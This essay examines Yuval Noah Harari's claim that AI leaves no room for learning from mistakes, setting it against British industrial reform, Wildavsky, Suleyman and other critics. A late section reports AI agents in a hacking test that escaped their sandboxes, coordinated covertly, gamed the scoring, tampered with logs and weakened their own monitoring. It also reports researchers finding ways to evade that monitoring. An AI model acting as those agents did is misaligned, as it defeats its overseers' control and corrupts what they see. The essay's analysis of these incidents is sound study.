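Harari's list covers the disasters, but other countries dealt with the same industrial problems through a long series of small and often inadequate laws. Britain's Parliament first limited children's work in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but hardly anyone enforced the rules. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older ones. It also created paid inspectors because the earlier laws had failed. In 1842 Parliament banned women, girls and boys under ten from working underground in mines, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile factories to ten hours a day. The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up health boards, and another in 1875 required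 local authorities to provide drains and clean water.

One of these reforms produced something close to a real experiment. Sewage from London's growing population ran into the Thames, and several companies pumped the river's water to people's homes. An Act of 1852 gave them until 1855 to stop drawing water from the tidal part of the river. When cholera returned in 1854, the Lambeth company had already moved its intake upstream, but its competitor Southwark and Vauxhall had not. Both companies had pipes in many of the same streets. The doctor John Snow traced which company supplied the houses where people had died, and found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers in the first seven weeks, against 37 among Lambeth's. More than a thousand people died in houses with the dirtier water, but the law already required the remedy, and it was in place everywhere within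 a few years.

Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales rose from about 41 years in 1841 to about 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century and 69 by around 1950. Historians still argue over how much of this came from sanitation and how much from better food and wages. The gains came later for infants. In both the 1840s and 1900, about 150 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. By 1950 the figure had fallen to about 30. Parliament let two generations of children grow up in filthy towns before infant mortality fell, and it was far less attentive to the people it ruled overseas.

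In 1800, more than four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, compared with about four in a hundred now. Harari's C-minus is a harsh grade for a tenfold fall in child mortality, even if he is grading how people got there. Soviet citizens shared in some of these gains, growing taller and healthier in the first decades after the Second World War before progress stalled in the 1970s. This suggests that much of the benefit came from industry and medicine, under very different governments.

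### Did people need the catastrophes to learn?

Britain, Germany and Russia all had steam engines, railways and crowded industrial towns, yet the results ranged from factory inspectors to man-made famine and death camps. This is good evidence for Harari's view that technology is not destiny. But people had found workable answers to many industrial problems before the worst regimes came to power, which counts against his older metaphor of failed experiments as tuition fees. Germany pioneered some of these answers under Otto von Bismarck, whose government introduced health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889.

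In Harari's defense, the disasters did teach real lessons, some of them hard to foresee. After 1945 western European governments built much larger welfare states, partly because they remembered the Depression and feared communism. West Germany's 1949 constitution weakened the presidency and allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a new one, because its drafters had seen how the previous republic collapsed. But Bismarck had introduced social insurance out of fear of revolution decades before any communist state existed, and New Zealand and Sweden were expanding their welfare systems in the 1930s without having gone through a dictatorship. The catastrophes may have made reform more urgent and more thorough, but people did not need them to discover that it worked.

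Germany had an unemployment insurance scheme from 1927, but the government dismantled it between 1930 and 1932, when millions were out of work. This weakens the second step of Harari's argument, that societies had to find out by trying, and makes the danger look less like a matter of ignorance.

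## Whether AI rules out learning by trial and error

The industrial powers made terrible mistakes, but enough people and institutions survived each one to do better afterwards. Harari doubts that humanity will get that chance with AI. He gives four reasons, and only the last would rule out trial and error altogether.

### Why AI might be different

The reason he gives most often is that AI is an agent rather than a tool. In the London debate, which The Economist recorded, he pointed out that President Truman, not the atom bomb, decided to bomb Hiroshima. An AI, by contrast, can do harm that no person chose. Harari imagined an AI that invents financial products too complicated for any human to understand, earns billions of dollars with them and brings down the world economy. He said something similar happened in 2007 and 2008, when only a handful of mathematicians understood the products behind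 the crash and so nobody regulated them. Governments recovered from that crisis, but they would find it much harder to learn from one that nobody could explain.

He also thinks AI moves too fast. In October 2024 he told an audience in California that people are extremely adaptable but "need time to adapt", in a conversation that the Center for Humane Technology published as *We Are at a "Turning Point in History"*. His example was social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase user engagement, and trial and error showed that outrage worked best. Harari blames the algorithms for destabilising democracies all over the world, which is more than anyone has proved. But the example does show that an algorithm can experiment on millions of people before they know it. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who was on stage with him, added that by the time the harm was obvious,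 politicians could not win elections without the platforms, so it was very hard to go back.

Another reason is that states can now do far more damage. Harari bases his phrase "less room for error" on this, but the point applies to any serious mistake since the invention of nuclear weapons, with or without AI. The Cold War offers some evidence against him, because the United States and the Soviet Union learned from a near miss. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they had set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. But only people who survive their near misses can study them, so the record probably looks more reassuring than it should.

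Harari's last reason is that people may lose control and never get it back. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he told a London audience in October 2026 that people are still in control, but that after the wrong decisions the world could "within a very short time" be in the hands of something else. He said there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. The comparison is weak because chickens didn't design humans or decide what to connect them to. It also fits badly with his remark in 2023 that intelligence is overrated. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. If people did lose control for good, they could not correct the mistake, however well they understood it.

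The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about existential risks in general in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors," so they have to foresee the danger and act before it arrives. This follows from his definition, so it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether a particular AI system carries such a risk, or how large the risk is.

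### What a survived mistake is worth

People may still learn from smaller mistakes before they make one that nobody recovers from. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose that people try ten new AI systems, one after another, and that each trial has a 5 per cent chance of an unrecoverable failure. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the total risk is about 40 per cent.

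Now suppose that each trial people survive teaches them enough to halve the risk of the next. The risks are then 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on, and the total risk of disaster is about 10 per cent. Roughly half of that comes from the first trial, before anyone has learned anything. Further trials would add almost nothing, whereas a hundred trials at a constant 5 per cent would almost certainly end in disaster.

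The result depends heavily on the rate of learning. If each survived trial reduces the next risk by only a tenth, the total is about 28 per cent. If each survived trial halves the next risk, but each new system would otherwise be twice as dangerous as the last, the two effects cancel out and the total is 40 per cent again.

Harari and his critics disagree mainly about whether people can learn enough from small errors before a large one occurs. Factory inspectors could learn from small errors because they saw the same abuses year after year. People may not be able to learn about AI this way, because a system capable of taking control might behave well for as long as they could switch it off. A long run of successful trials would then be little evidence of how the system would behave once they couldn't.

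### The case for learning along the way

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the classic defence of trial and error, *Searching for Safety*, in 1988. He objected to the rule that nobody should try anything new without proof that it is safe, which he called trial without error. His opening example was that joggers are more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but regular running lowers their overall risk, so avoiding the first danger would leave them less safe. Wildavsky thought much the same was true of new technology. People rarely know in advance which dangers are real, and money they spend guarding against the wrong ones is not available when a real one arrives. He preferred to build up resilience, meaning the knowledge, wealth and flexibility to cope with whatever goes wrong.

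Wildavsky was writing about risks such as chemicals and nuclear power stations, where society would survive an accident. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued in *No Moral Nukes*, a 1980 article against nuclear power, that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect that the errors will be small, and if they can recognise and correct them quickly. Each of Harari's four reasons is a reason to think that AI will fail one of these conditions.

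Mustafa Suleyman was more optimistic than Harari in 2023, but he didn't want to rely on trial and error alone. He said people had feared that blogs and podcasts would destroy trust in the news, but that "we've adapted incredibly well" despite the turbulence. He called Harari's comparison of AI with an alien invasion unhelpful. He argued that AI systems are autonomous only if engineers build that ability in, so engineers can choose to leave it out.

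Suleyman therefore supported the precautionary principle, even though AI had not yet caused harm on a large scale, and accepted that some of its benefits might have to wait. He wanted companies to attack their own models to find weaknesses, and to share what they found as airlines do after an accident. He described autonomy as "a pretty dangerous set of methods" and said the same of AI that improves its own code. He thought any company that wanted to experiment with these should need a licence and independent oversight. His belief that AI can remain a tool depends on people choosing not to build certain kinds of AI, but companies went on to build agents.

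Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 and argued in his 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* for very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. In November 2026 he and Harari met again for The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*, a conversation on a Microsoft site. They discussed whether a future of vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. In 2023 they had mainly discussed what AI might do within five years.

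The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Harari more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and this would give institutions the time Harari asks for. They think people can control an AI system without making it perfectly trustworthy, by restricting what it has access to, monitoring it and shutting it down, as they already do with other software. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to prohibition, and they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single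 points of failure.

This argument is weak because it addresses only how fast people adopt AI. If a bank takes ten years to install a new system, its regulator has ten years to prepare, but slow adoption does not protect against an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

Niall Ferguson attacks Harari himself, calling him a historian turned prophet whose alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship", and says that doom rather than history sold his books. He also notes that Harari warned about the climate in *Sapiens* and about information technology in *Homo Deus*. The Daily Economy's review, *Icarus to AI*, says *Nexus* is "not really historical" and describes its contents as facts, "or claims that might be facts". These criticisms are partly right, since Harari's account of Nazism as an attempt to manage industry leaves out most of what made it Nazism. But poor history would damage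 only his comparison, because whether people can regain control of an AI system has little to do with the Third Reich. Ferguson doesn't find the danger absurd either, and in 2023 he wrote a Bloomberg column called *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July.

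OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it apart from the others, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had found a way to cheat across the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from Argentina's national defence university. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their scores. When the report appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, readers noticed that one agent had called the plan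 malicious and refused to take part.

This incident supports Harari's distinction between agents and tools. No employee chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to cooperate, and the agents did in hours what a human team might have needed weeks to organise. It also counts against Suleyman's hope that autonomy would stay under licence. But the agents were seeking higher test scores, not power, and the failures of isolation and monitoring were familiar to security engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a normal accident, though it happened before any customer was involved.

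The incident meets Goodin's first condition, because the damage was small enough to recover from. Whether it meets the second is more doubtful, because the problem got worse before OpenAI had fixed it. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and change the evaluation's settings.

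OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and let outsiders investigate. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a longer examination, in which two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all such runs and evaluations for its most capable models. People noticed an error, investigated it and changed a practice, much as Wildavsky would have hoped. But in October OpenAI also disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026),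 so this lesson probably did not halve the risk.

The investigation also fell short of Suleyman's model, aviation, where airlines learn from crashes partly because they cannot choose what the investigator sees. A commenter on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and wanted a law to require this if companies would not agree.

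### Arguing from history about something new

Harari says people have never seen anything like AI, yet he uses the Industrial Revolution to predict what will happen. He can defend this because his comparison is mainly about people. If they did so badly with machines that only did what their operators wanted, they will probably do worse with machines that act for themselves. This inference is reasonable, but people today also know things that nobody knew in 1800, including how dictatorships work and the harm they do.

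The comparison is much less useful for the danger that Harari now puts first. All his failed experiments were human mistakes, and other people could fight those who made them. "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human," he said in 2026, according to The Nerve. If he is right, the worst outcome of AI has no counterpart in industrial history, and the record of Hitler and Stalin can't show how likely it is. That record can still shed light on the older danger that people will use AI to build another tyranny. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes his fear that such a regime could prevent anyone from exposing what it does. A tyranny like that might last far longer than Stalin's, even if no AI took control.

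Harari's praise for self-correcting mechanisms raises a different difficulty, because they work by trial and error. He contrasts the Bible, which resists revision, with the American manual of psychiatric disorders, which its editors revise and sometimes repudiate, according to *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki. But people can be harmed before an error is corrected. Many suffered because the manual classed homosexuality as a disorder until American psychiatrists voted to remove it in 1973. Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a blog post that agrees with Harari about the value of self-correction, says he overestimates how fast and how well it works.

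Harari's position is consistent only if he treats two kinds of error differently. Courts, newspapers and elections can deal with even very bad errors if they survive them, but people have to prevent in advance any error that would destroy these institutions or put them under the control of something else. Harari never clearly says where the boundary lies. It matters because preventing every error in advance would be far too burdensome for ordinary software, while relying on later correction would be reckless for a system that might escape control.

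### Tests, institutions and time

In a 2023 passage that Econlib quotes, Harari compared AI companies to drug companies, which cannot release a new medicine before testing its short-term and long-term side effects. Drug testing is a careful form of trial and error. A company gives the drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds and then to thousands, so it finds most of the dangerous effects while few people are exposed. AI companies could release their models in similar stages.

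But Harari has also explained why this would not be enough, saying in the 2024 conversation that "there is no way to test history in a laboratory". A company can check whether its model helps people make weapons, but it cannot find out what will happen when armies and political parties all over the world have it. Testing an AI agent may itself be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

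His second remedy is to build new institutions. In London he argued against relying on rigid rules and asked for "living institutions" that can understand new developments and react quickly. He said that only the companies developing AI really understood it, and that governments and universities lacked the people and money to keep up. An outside body would need people, money and public trust. When asked whether people could create such a body, he said he didn't know.

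By October 2026 Harari was also asking people not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. He did not want to stop all AI development, and recommended using existing systems in medicine and transport. This proposal follows more directly than his others from the danger of losing control, because it gives up only the trials most likely to end in unrecoverable failure. Getting everyone to agree is difficult. Harari said in 2024 that most people leading the AI companies would like to slow down but believe their competitors would not. He described the 2023 pause letter as "a PR trick" that nobody expected to work.

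Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since proposed slowing everyone down by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Harari, Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover, and large companies can usually afford regulation better than small ones. But the outside evaluators would provide some of the independent scrutiny Harari asked for in London.

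Harari says people took generations to learn how to run an industrial society, while Amodei is asking for two or three months between models. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in published their report about six weeks after the week they studied. METR's findings about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring came out more than three months after that week, when a 90-day wait would already have ended.
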